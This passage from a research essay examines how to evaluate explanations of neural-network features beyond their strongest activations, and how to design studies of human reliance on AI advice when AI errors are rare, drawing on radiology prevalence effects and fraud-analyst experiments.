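This harder test would be unfair if a unit did one thing at the highest activations and something unrelated at lower ones, because the explanatory images would then give no information about the test images. Zimmermann and colleagues expect similar behaviour throughout because activations form a single smooth peak rather than separate clusters. But a single peak doesn't rule out different behaviours, since two bell curves of equal size and width merge into one peak if their centres are less than two standard deviations apart. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) reports that, within the same neuron, the activations for different concepts form roughly bell-shaped curves with different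 centres.

But if a unit mixes concepts in this way, that is another reason not to describe it from its strongest images alone. A milder objection is that less extreme images differ less from each other, so some of the drop could occur even if participants understood the unit well.

### GPT-4's descriptions of GPT-2

Bills and colleagues had GPT-4 describe all 307,200 neurons in a version of GPT-2, an older language model. They gave it the passages that activated each neuron most strongly, which worked better than random passages, according to Bau Lab's teaching page *Automated Interpretability*. GPT-4 then simulated each neuron's activations on other passages.

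Random passages also work poorly for this test because neurons are rarely active. If a neuron fires on one passage in a thousand, ten random passages have a 99% chance of containing no activity, so there is usually nothing to correlate with the predictions. Paulo and colleagues describe the standard solution as a "top-and-random" test, which mixes the passages that activate the neuron most strongly with random ones.

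Mixing the strongest activating passages with random non-activating ones mainly tests whether a description separates these two extremes. In the invented example, the description "years" has a 77% chance of classifying every passage correctly when the test uses the five strongest passages and five random non-activating ones. If five random activating passages replaced the five strongest, it would have almost no chance of doing so.

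OpenAI's summary of the work reports that just over 1,000 descriptions, or about 0.3%, scored at least 0.8, where 1 is perfect. The vast majority scored poorly. OpenAI interprets a score of at least 0.8 to mean that the description accounts for most of a neuron's "top-activating behavior", which is rightly a narrower claim than that it accounts for most of the neuron's behaviour.

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested the same descriptions more strictly in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*. Under their test, a neuron described as standing for a concept should fire on all text that refers to the concept and on no other text. Even the descriptions with the highest GPT-4 confidence had high error rates. The researchers also intervened on the neurons and found little or none of the effect on the model that the descriptions implied. A high score on a mixture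 of top and random passages therefore doesn't establish that a description is accurate in general or that it captures what the neuron does in the model.

### Testing across the full range of activations

Paulo and colleagues measured how much the choice of examples matters by writing descriptions from different samples and testing them all the same way. They used more than 500 sparse-autoencoder features. For each feature, they sorted the activating passages by activation strength, divided them into ten equal groups, and tested the descriptions on ten passages from each group plus 100 non-activating passages.

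The table shows the median scores. In all three tests, a useless description should score about 0.5. The last column comes from a method that takes less compute, in which a small model ranks passages by their similarity to the description. Its score is the chance that an activating passage ranks above a non-activating one.

| Examples used to write the description | Fuzzing | Detection | Similarity |
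|---|---|---|---|
| The strongest | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Some from each level of activation | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Random activating passages | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| None (random description) | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

Descriptions based on the strongest examples came last in fuzzing and detection but first on similarity, so the scoring method can reverse the ranking. The fuzzing result probably deserves more weight, because people's ratings of how well descriptions fitted individual passages correlated more strongly with the fuzzing scores (0.69) than with the similarity scores (0.32).

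The differences between the samples are four points or less, while the middle half of the features spans about 20 points in each test. The choice of sample can matter much more for individual features, in either direction. For one feature, the strongest passages led to a description about buffers, in the sense of things that separate or protect. A sample from the whole range also included words such as "buff" and "Buffy", and the resulting broader description raised the detection score from 0.74 to 0.93.

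For another feature, the description based on the strongest passages was about food, especially leftovers, and scored 0.89. The description based on the sample from the whole range was a vague one about prepositions, articles and words for possession or quantity. It scored only 0.54, apparently because the weaker examples hid the pattern.

Descriptions based on the strongest passages were better than the others at rejecting non-activating text, but they missed more of the weak activations. Paulo and colleagues point out that a test with only the strongest passages would not have shown this weakness. A researcher using such a test could easily conclude that the strongest passages are the best basis for a description.

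Sampling across activation levels is now in regular use. Neuronpedia, a website that publishes descriptions of features, defines its fuzzing score this way.

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) argues more generally against extreme samples. It proposes two checks for any scoring method, which test whether the score changes when some of a concept's labels are missing and when extra ones are added. Several common methods fail, including top-and-random sampling and tests that use only highly activating inputs. In tests that use only highly activating inputs, the description "any text" would get a perfect score because it matches every passage, just as participants who reject all advice get a perfect score in a study that shows only AI errors.

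In vision models, tests that go beyond the strongest activations also favour methods that describe the whole range of activations. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) compared five ways of describing neurons, using 100 neurons from each of two models. Online workers judged whether each description applied to images, with 90 images per neuron. The best method was Linear Explanations, which Oikarinen and Weng (2024) introduced in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*. It describes a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts, such as 2.78 × snowmobile + 2.60 × ski + 1.97 × sled, and chooses the weights to predict activations on every image, not just those that activate the neuron most strongly.

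The paper suggests that the method won because it was the only one of the five designed to explain the whole range. That is plausible, but it also means that the method had an advantage because the test measured what it was built to do. Oikarinen worked on both the method and the comparison. However, the five methods ranked in the same order when an AI model did the scoring, so the ranking does not depend on one kind of judge.

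### Text that looks right but doesn't activate the feature

Sampling across activation levels shows whether a description is too narrow. To find out whether it is too broad, researchers need inputs that fit the description but don't activate the feature.

The research group EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that activates on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The description "the word 'stop' after 'don't'" is too narrow because it leaves out "won't", while "the word 'stop'" is too broad. Random passages that don't activate the feature rarely contain "stop", so testing on them is unlikely to show that the second description is too broad.

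Paulo and colleagues suggest using similar features to find harder passages. A sparse autoencoder gives each feature a direction in the model's activity, and features with similar directions tend to fire on similar text. Passages that activate a neighbouring feature but not the one being explained therefore make good counterexamples. Paulo and colleagues cite earlier work in which a significant fraction of descriptions couldn't distinguish between such neighbours, but they used random non-activating passages for their own scores.

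A later paper, *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), includes both kinds of test. For each feature, it uses up to 50 activating passages from across its activation range, 50 random inactive passages, and 50 harder inactive passages on which a similar feature fires. It reports results for the random and harder passages separately, which matters because a single average would depend on the number of each. Two language models write the descriptions, and each tests the other's. This makes it less likely that a description scores well only because its writer and judge share a misunderstanding.

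Researchers can also create examples to test a particular description. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) had an AI agent propose competing descriptions of a feature and test them with targeted prompts. For the invented feature, such an agent could test the descriptions "years" and "battles" with one sentence about a film's release year and another about a battle with no date. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando report better descriptions than a language model produces in a single attempt.

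A feature may also fail to activate on text where it should, and collecting passages that do activate it can't reveal this. For example, a mathematics feature may not activate on a passage about algebra because a more specific algebra feature activates instead. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) therefore tests whether features activate on text similar to their activating examples, without relying on a written description. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) uses paraphrases, and warns that a feature may look coherent on its strongest examples but stop activating when those examples are reworded. The feature itself is then less reliable than its strongest examples suggest, and rewording its description would not fix that.

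### Do the strongest activations matter most?

Researchers who focus on the strongest activations can argue that these affect the model's output most. If weak activations are mostly noise, a description that ignores them leaves out little of importance, and a test that gives them equal weight is too harsh.

Oikarinen and Weng calculated how much of each neuron's total effect in ResNet-50, an image classifier, came from the images that activated it most. They set each neuron's activation to zero in turn and measured how much the classifier's accuracy and loss (a measure of prediction error) changed for each image.

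| Images with the highest activations | Share of the neuron's total effect |
|---|---|
| Top 0.03% | 0.26% |
| Top 0.2% | 1.52% |
| Top 10% | 31.42% |
| Top 50% | 77.46% |

Strong activations do matter more individually, so the defence is correct on that point. An image in the top 0.2% had nearly eight times the average effect, and one in the top 10% had about three times. But the images with the very strongest activations are so few that together they account for little of the effect. The first row corresponds to the 15 images per neuron that one popular description method uses.

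These figures may somewhat overstate the importance of weak activations. The researchers added up the sizes of the changes regardless of direction, so many tiny changes that cancel out in practice still count towards the total. Strong activations also mattered more in the last group of layers, but even there the top 10% of images accounted for only 39% of the effect.

Weaker activations can also have a clear meaning of their own. One neuron in the same classifier responded to snow and skiing at high activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones. A description based only on the images that activate it most strongly would leave out the animals.

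The defence may work better for sparse autoencoders, which researchers use because each feature is more likely to have a single meaning. In a 2026 supplement to *Beyond Top Activations*, Oikarinen suggests that the strongest inputs alone may describe these features better than they describe ordinary neurons. Paulo and colleagues' results only partly support this. Using only the strongest examples lowered the median detection score for such features by just two points, but the "buffer" feature shows that the loss can be much larger.

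Changing the input can directly test whether the object named in a neuron's description causes the neuron to activate. *LINE* (2026) removed the named object from images and left the rest of the scene as it was. Removing a volcano or a steam train reduced the corresponding neuron's activation almost to zero. This is good evidence that those objects caused the strong activations in those images, but it can't show whether something else activates the same neurons more weakly in other images.

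Researchers who believe that strong activations matter more can still test a description across the full range of activations and weight each passage by its effect on the output. If the 200 passages with years each had three times the effect of each of the other 800, the description "years" would cover 600 of 1,400 units of effect. Its score would be 43%, compared with 20% without weighting and 100% in a test with only the strongest passages.

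## Can a study keep AI errors as rare as in use and still test explanations?

Weighting can also help in studies of AI advice. An explanation's value in use depends on how people behave when AI errors are rare, but an experiment with few errors provides little evidence about how people respond to them.

### How little evidence rare errors provide

Suppose an AI is wrong on 5% of cases and each participant judges 20 cases drawn at random. The average participant sees one error, but the chance of seeing none is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. In a study of 300 participants, about 108 would see no wrong advice to accept or reject.

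The 300 participants make 6,000 judgements in total, but only about 300 of these concern wrong outputs, compared with 3,000 in a balanced sample. If half of the participants see an explanation, the 95% margin of error for its effect on over-reliance is about 11 percentage points with the natural-rate sample and less than 4 with the balanced one, even if we treat every judgement as independent. If the explanation cut over-reliance from 50% to 42%, the natural-rate study would probably miss the effect, while the balanced study would almost certainly detect it.

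Making sessions long enough to show each participant many errors is impractical. If the AI is wrong in 5% of cases, a participant would have to judge 200 cases to see ten errors, which would take over an hour at the 20 seconds per case that the used-car experiment required. Researchers can instead give each participant exactly one error, but 300 participants would then provide only 300 judgements of wrong outputs.

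### Over-sampling errors and reweighting the results

Researchers can instead show more errors than people would meet in use, and correct for this afterwards:

1. Sort the AI's outputs into correct and wrong ones, and draw cases at random from each group, for example 14 correct and six wrong ones per participant.
2. For each condition, calculate acceptance of correct advice and acceptance of wrong advice separately.
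3. Put both rates into the accuracy formula, using the AI's expected accuracy in use instead of its accuracy in the sample.
4. Repeat the calculation for a range of error shares and plot the results. Each condition appears as a straight line, and where two lines cross, the ranking of those two conditions reverses.

With 300 participants, this design gives 1,800 judgements of wrong outputs. The plot helps because nobody knows exactly how often the AI will be wrong in future use, and readers may want to use it on harder or easier cases than the researchers had in mind.

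The table below applies the method to two experiments. Mishra and colleagues report that, across all conditions of the used-car experiment, participants rejected a correct AI verdict in 20.8% of trials and a wrong one in 9.7%. The AI was right on 75% of the listings, so participants rejected about 28% of its correct verdicts and 39% of its wrong ones. In *EduPanel* (2026), researchers planted errors in some of the output of an AI system that rates teaching videos. Experts who checked the output caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly flagged 10% of the correct outputs.

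| AI error share | Used cars: correct decisions | Used cars: justified rejections | Teaching videos: justified flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55.5% | 58% | 81% |
| 25% | 63.9% | 32% | 59% |
| 10% | 68.9% | 13% | 33% |
| 5% | 70.6% | 7% | 19% |

If half of the AI's video ratings were wrong, an expert who flagged one as wrong would usually be right. If the experts behaved the same way but only 5% of the ratings were wrong, about four out of five flags would be false alarms.

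Reweighting works only if the extra errors resemble those that occur in use. The experts caught 29% of the planted errors that were two points off and 55% of those that were four points off. If most natural errors are small, the overall catch rate of 44% is too high an estimate for real use. Researchers can avoid this problem by using the AI's real errors, but they need a large pool of labelled outputs. If 5% of outputs are wrong, finding 100 different errors takes about 2,000 outputs.

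The method also assumes that the rates at which people accept correct advice and wrong advice would stay the same if errors were rare. There is a good deal of evidence against this, most of it from research on how people search for things.

### People miss more targets when targets are rare

In visual search experiments, participants look for a target, such as a letter T among many Ls. The target's prevalence is the share of displays that contain it. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7% of targets when prevalence was 50%, 16% when it was 10%, and 30% when it was 1%. This rise in misses as targets become rarer is called the prevalence effect. False alarms usually fall as misses rise, which suggests that people mainly raise their threshold for reporting a target.

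People checking an AI's work are looking for its errors. If errors become rare, we would expect people to accept a larger share of both the wrong and the correct advice. *You shall not pass* studied a similar task, in which people compared faces to detect fake IDs. When mismatches were rare, participants missed more of them but made fewer mistakes on genuine matches. Their threshold for calling a pair a mismatch changed much more than their ability to tell matches from mismatches.

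In the earlier example of pure doubt, the acceptance rates of people who had seen many failures would give an accuracy of about 79% when reweighted to an error share of 5%. But if rare errors restored their earlier trust, their accuracy would be about 87%. Reweighting would therefore make them look less accurate and less over-reliant than they would be in use.

The rarity of targets seems to affect people's responses mainly when they can learn how rare the targets are. In *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025) asked novices and medical professionals to spot blast cells, abnormal white blood cells that are often a sign of leukaemia. They reduced the share of blast cells from 50% to 20% without telling participants. When participants received feedback after each image, both groups became more reluctant to report blast cells,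 although the professionals changed less. Without feedback, the reduction had little or no effect. Among the novices who received feedback first, prevalence didn't detectably affect how well they could tell blast cells from other cells (*d′*).

Experiments on explanations often don't tell participants whether the AI was right, so participants may not notice that the sample contains unusually many errors. The extra errors are then less likely to distort their behaviour, which makes reweighting safer in that respect. But people who use an AI for months may learn that it is usually right and accept more of its advice than participants did in the experiment.

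Practice rounds can also have lasting effects. Novices who did the feedback task first remained reluctant to report blast cells when feedback stopped and half of the images contained them again. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, a review, describes lab studies where practice with many targets and full feedback seemed to help people find rare targets later. Training people on a balanced set of AI outputs may therefore make them more vigilant in the main task, even if AI errors are as rare there as in use.

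*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) separated the cases that teach people about prevalence from the cases that measure their performance. In a field experiment, 290 users of a medical labelling app classified images of blood cells. Two thirds of the images came without feedback, and 20% of these showed blast cells. The other third came with feedback, and either 20% or 50% of these showed blast cells. People in the 50% group missed fewer blast cells among the images without feedback, but raised more false alarms.

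### What radiologists do about rare disease

Radiology researchers have the same problem as researchers who study rare AI errors. Cancer appears in roughly 0.3% of screening mammograms, so a radiologist would have to examine hundreds of them to see one cancer. Researchers therefore often use samples in which disease is more common than in practice.

An influential laboratory study by Gur and colleagues (2003) suggested that enrichment does little harm. It found no detectable difference between prevalence levels in its 14 readers' area under the ROC curve (AUC), the chance that a reader rates a random diseased case as more suspicious than a random healthy one. But AUC measures only discrimination, so a reader can keep the same AUC while reporting far fewer cases as suspicious. *The prevalence effect in a laboratory environment* (Gur, Bandos and colleagues, 2007) reanalysed the data and found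 that prevalence had affected the readers' confidence ratings. According to *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013), this effect was consistent with a shift in threshold.

Evans and colleagues tested the effect in a working clinic. Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal workload of 14 radiologists, slowly enough to keep the prevalence of cancer at about 1%. Nine months later, six of the radiologists read all 100 cases in a laboratory, where the prevalence was 50%. They missed 12% of the cancers there, compared with 30% in the clinic. The false positive rate was 27% in the laboratory and 20% in the clinic, a difference that could have been due to chance.

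This is close to a direct test of reweighting, which fails. Adjusting the laboratory results to a prevalence of 1% would change the overall accuracy but leave the predicted miss rate at 12%, less than half the rate in the clinic. Evans and colleagues acknowledge that the clinic and the laboratory also differed in other ways, and readers in the laboratory knew that no patient depended on them. They argue that this should have made the readers less careful, if anything, so it's hard to attribute the extra misses in the clinic to motivation.

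Experiments that change only what radiologists expect have found smaller effects. In *The effect of abnormality-prevalence expectation on expert observer performance and visual search*, Reed, Ryan and colleagues had 22 experienced radiologists read the same 30 chest X-rays, half of them abnormal, with different expectations about how many were abnormal. A study covered by Health Imaging's *Radiology* found no evidence that such expectations affected experts' skill. The researchers argued that laboratories might therefore choose whatever prevalence gives the most statistical power.

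However, expectations affected how long people looked. *An empirical investigation into the role of subjective prior probability* summarises two experiments by Reed's group. Radiologists spent an average of 8–10 seconds on a normal X-ray when they expected 9 of the 30 to be abnormal, and 17–18 seconds when they expected 22. If people likewise spend less time checking an AI they expect to be right, they may also spend less time reading its explanations. An explanation that works well in a balanced sample might then have little effect in use.

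Willis (2012) found that junior doctors' error rates in reading X-rays could change with prevalence, and thought the most plausible reason was that the doctors adjusted their threshold in response to earlier results.

Some researchers tell readers about the enrichment. *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound* used 129 malignant and 129 benign lesions and told readers that the numbers were about equal, citing published recommendations for this type of study. The researchers say this reduces the distortion that undisclosed enrichment can cause. They are also cautious about measures that depend on prevalence, such as the share of positive diagnoses that are correct. Disclosure probably makes readers' expectations more uniform, but a reader who knows that about half of the lesions are malignant may still use a different threshold than in a clinic.

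### Experiments that change how often the AI is wrong

The experiments with handwritten digits varied the share of errors but measured people's ratings rather than whether they followed advice. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) measured whether people would pay to use the AI. In this preregistered experiment, 577 people watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and fail on one, three or five. They then bid for the chance to use it on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success.

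The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. If the tool had succeeded as often for the participants as in the demonstration, each use would have been worth 45, 35 or 25 cents, respectively. Bids therefore appropriately fell as errors increased, but by much less than the tool's apparent value did. Participants wrote their own prompts, so they may reasonably have expected a different success rate. Bids did not differ significantly between errors on simple diagrams and errors on complex ones.

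This supports the idea that people rely less on an AI after seeing more errors. But participants bid before they saw the tool's output, so the experiment can't show whether frequent errors made them better at recognising when the output was wrong. It also didn't test explanations.

In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) followed people's decisions over a longer series of problems. For each version of their task, they drew ten sequences of 30 problems and randomly assigned each participant to one. The AI was right on 71% of problems in two versions and 64% in the third. Participants gave their own answer, saw the AI's advice and confidence, made a final decision, and learned the right answer. They then rated their trust from 0 to 10.

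A sequence at 71% accuracy contains about nine errors, so researchers can observe how each person responds to several. Using ten sequences also covers more cases than a fixed set would. Comparing the two accuracy levels doesn't isolate the effect of the error share, though, because the less accurate AI also overstated its confidence.

In the version with medical diagnoses, doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise. These are correlations, and a doctor may trust the AI more when she is unsure of her own judgement. But if trust causes part of the difference, acceptance rates will depend on how many errors people have seen. Suppose doctors' trust is high for 20% of their decisions in an experiment with many errors, but for 80% in ordinary use. At the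 rates above, they would accept about 12% of wrong diagnoses in the experiment and 22% in ordinary use.

### Two studies with the same fraud analysts

Two studies of fraud detection allow a rare comparison between reweighted results and what people did in a more realistic sample. In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) tested explanations on three professional analysts who reviewed purchases from an online shop. In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) later recruited the same analysts and changed the setup.

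In both studies, the analysts first saw only the details of each purchase, then also a model's risk score, and finally also an explanation of the score. Each explanation listed the six pieces of information that most influenced the score, according to one of three methods (LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter). All purchases in the first study, and most in the second, had scores in the middle range, where the shop normally asks a person to decide.

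| | 2021 study | 2022 study | Concerns the cases? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of fraud | About 50% | 15%, the actual rate | Yes |
| Purchases per condition | 200 or 300 | 500 | Yes |
| Possible decisions | Approve or decline | Approve, decline or escalate to a senior analyst | No |
| Main measure | Accuracy and speed | Money lost through wrong decisions, and speed | No |
| Placebo explanations | None | Random and irrelevant information | No |
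| Questions after each decision | Only about explanations | The same in every condition | No |
| Interviews afterwards | No | Yes | No |

The model gave a score instead of a verdict, so it gave no advice that could be counted as right or wrong, and the share of fraud isn't the AI's error rate. But the same arithmetic works if we replace the two acceptance rates with the share of frauds that analysts declined and the share of legitimate purchases that they approved. The middle column of the next table uses these rates to estimate the accuracy the first study would have found with 15% fraud.

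| Analysts saw | Accuracy in 2021 | 2021 results reweighted to 15% fraud | Accuracy in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase details only | 62.0% | 77.0% | 76.6% |
| Details and score | 51.0% | 72.1% | 82.2% |
| With LIME | 58.6% | 80.5% | 83.2% |
| With TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 78.1% | 80.9% |
| With SHAP | 59.7% | 79.5% | 81.9% |

Jesus and colleagues concluded that analysts were most accurate with the details alone. Reweighting the results is enough to reverse this, with higher accuracy for all three explanations than for the details alone. Explanations still appear to improve on the score alone by 6 to 8 points. That benefit disappeared in the second study, mainly because analysts did much better with the score alone than the reweighted results would suggest.

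Chance may account for part of this gap. The reweighted figure for the score alone has a margin of error of about 7 points, and Jesus and colleagues found no statistically significant improvement in accuracy when they added explanations to the score. The two studies' findings about explanations therefore differ less than the later paper suggests when it calls its conclusions drastically different. Their findings differ more clearly on the score itself, which reduced accuracy in the first study (p = 0.08) and raised it in the second (p = 0.03).

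In every condition, the analysts caught a larger share of frauds when fraud was rarer, which also doesn't fit a simple prevalence effect. With the score alone, they caught 25% of frauds when half of the purchases were fraudulent and 49% when 15% were. The published figures imply that they declined between 18% and 25% of purchases in the first study and between 12% and 22% in the second, so they hardly adjusted to the large difference in the amount of fraud. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that the analysts may have expected less fraud than the balanced sample contained, which fits these rates. By the second study, the analysts had also gained experience and could escalate difficult purchases.

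Amarasinghe and colleagues also changed how they measured success, which mattered independently of the cases. Because 15% of purchases were fraudulent, someone who approved everything would be right 85% of the time, more often than the analysts in any condition. The researchers therefore calculated the revenue lost through wrong decisions as a share of what perfect decisions would have earned. With the values they chose, approving a fraudulent purchase costs almost four times as much as declining a legitimate one of the same price.

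By this measure, analysts lost 8.9% with the score alone and between 9.7% and 11.6% with the real explanations, but the differences weren't significant. LIME had the highest accuracy and the highest loss. Losses were similar with random and irrelevant explanations, at 9.0% and 9.7%. The real explanations made analysts more confident but slowed them to between 58 and 67 seconds per purchase, compared with 51 with the score alone.

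Amarasinghe and colleagues made all their changes at once, so their study can't show which one caused the different conclusions. To isolate the effect of the share of fraud, they would have needed to vary it alone. Both studies also introduced the score and the explanations in a fixed order, which makes it hard to separate the effects of either from those of practice or fatigue.

### Combining rare and frequent errors in one study

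Researchers can test the reweighting assumption by randomly assigning some participants to a sample with many AI errors and others to one with errors at their natural rate, while keeping everything else, including the explanation, the same. If 300 people each judge 20 cases and the AI is wrong in 5% of them, the measured rate of accepting wrong advice has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points. That is precise enough to detect a shift as large as the one in the mammography study, but not a small one.

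If the acceptance rates differ, the two samples can still complement each other. The natural-rate sample provides about 5,700 judgements of correct outputs, so it measures acceptance of correct advice precisely. The sample with many errors provides a good estimate of discrimination. Suppose participants accept 90% of correct advice when errors are rare, and *d′* is 1.03 in the sample with many errors. In the notation of signal detection theory, acceptance of wrong advice (*F*) when errors are rare then follows from acceptance of correct advice (*H*):

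*z*(*F*) = *z*(*H*) − *d′* = 1.28 − 1.03 = 0.25

This corresponds to accepting about 60% of wrong advice. The calculation assumes that discrimination stays the same when errors become rare, which is more plausible than assuming that both acceptance rates stay the same. The assumption could still fail if people stop reading explanations once they expect the AI to be right, so researchers should compare the predicted 60% with the share of wrong advice that participants in the natural-rate sample accepted.

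Researchers could also adapt Epping and colleagues' design by giving feedback on only some cases and keeping AI errors in those cases as rare as in real use. Participants would learn from the feedback that the AI is usually right, and the cases without feedback could then contain enough errors to test the explanation. Epping and colleagues did the reverse, using frequent targets in the feedback to make people more alert to rare ones, so researchers would first need to check that participants don't notice the extra errors. The adapted design is most likely to work on tasks where people can't easily tell on their own that the AI is wrong.
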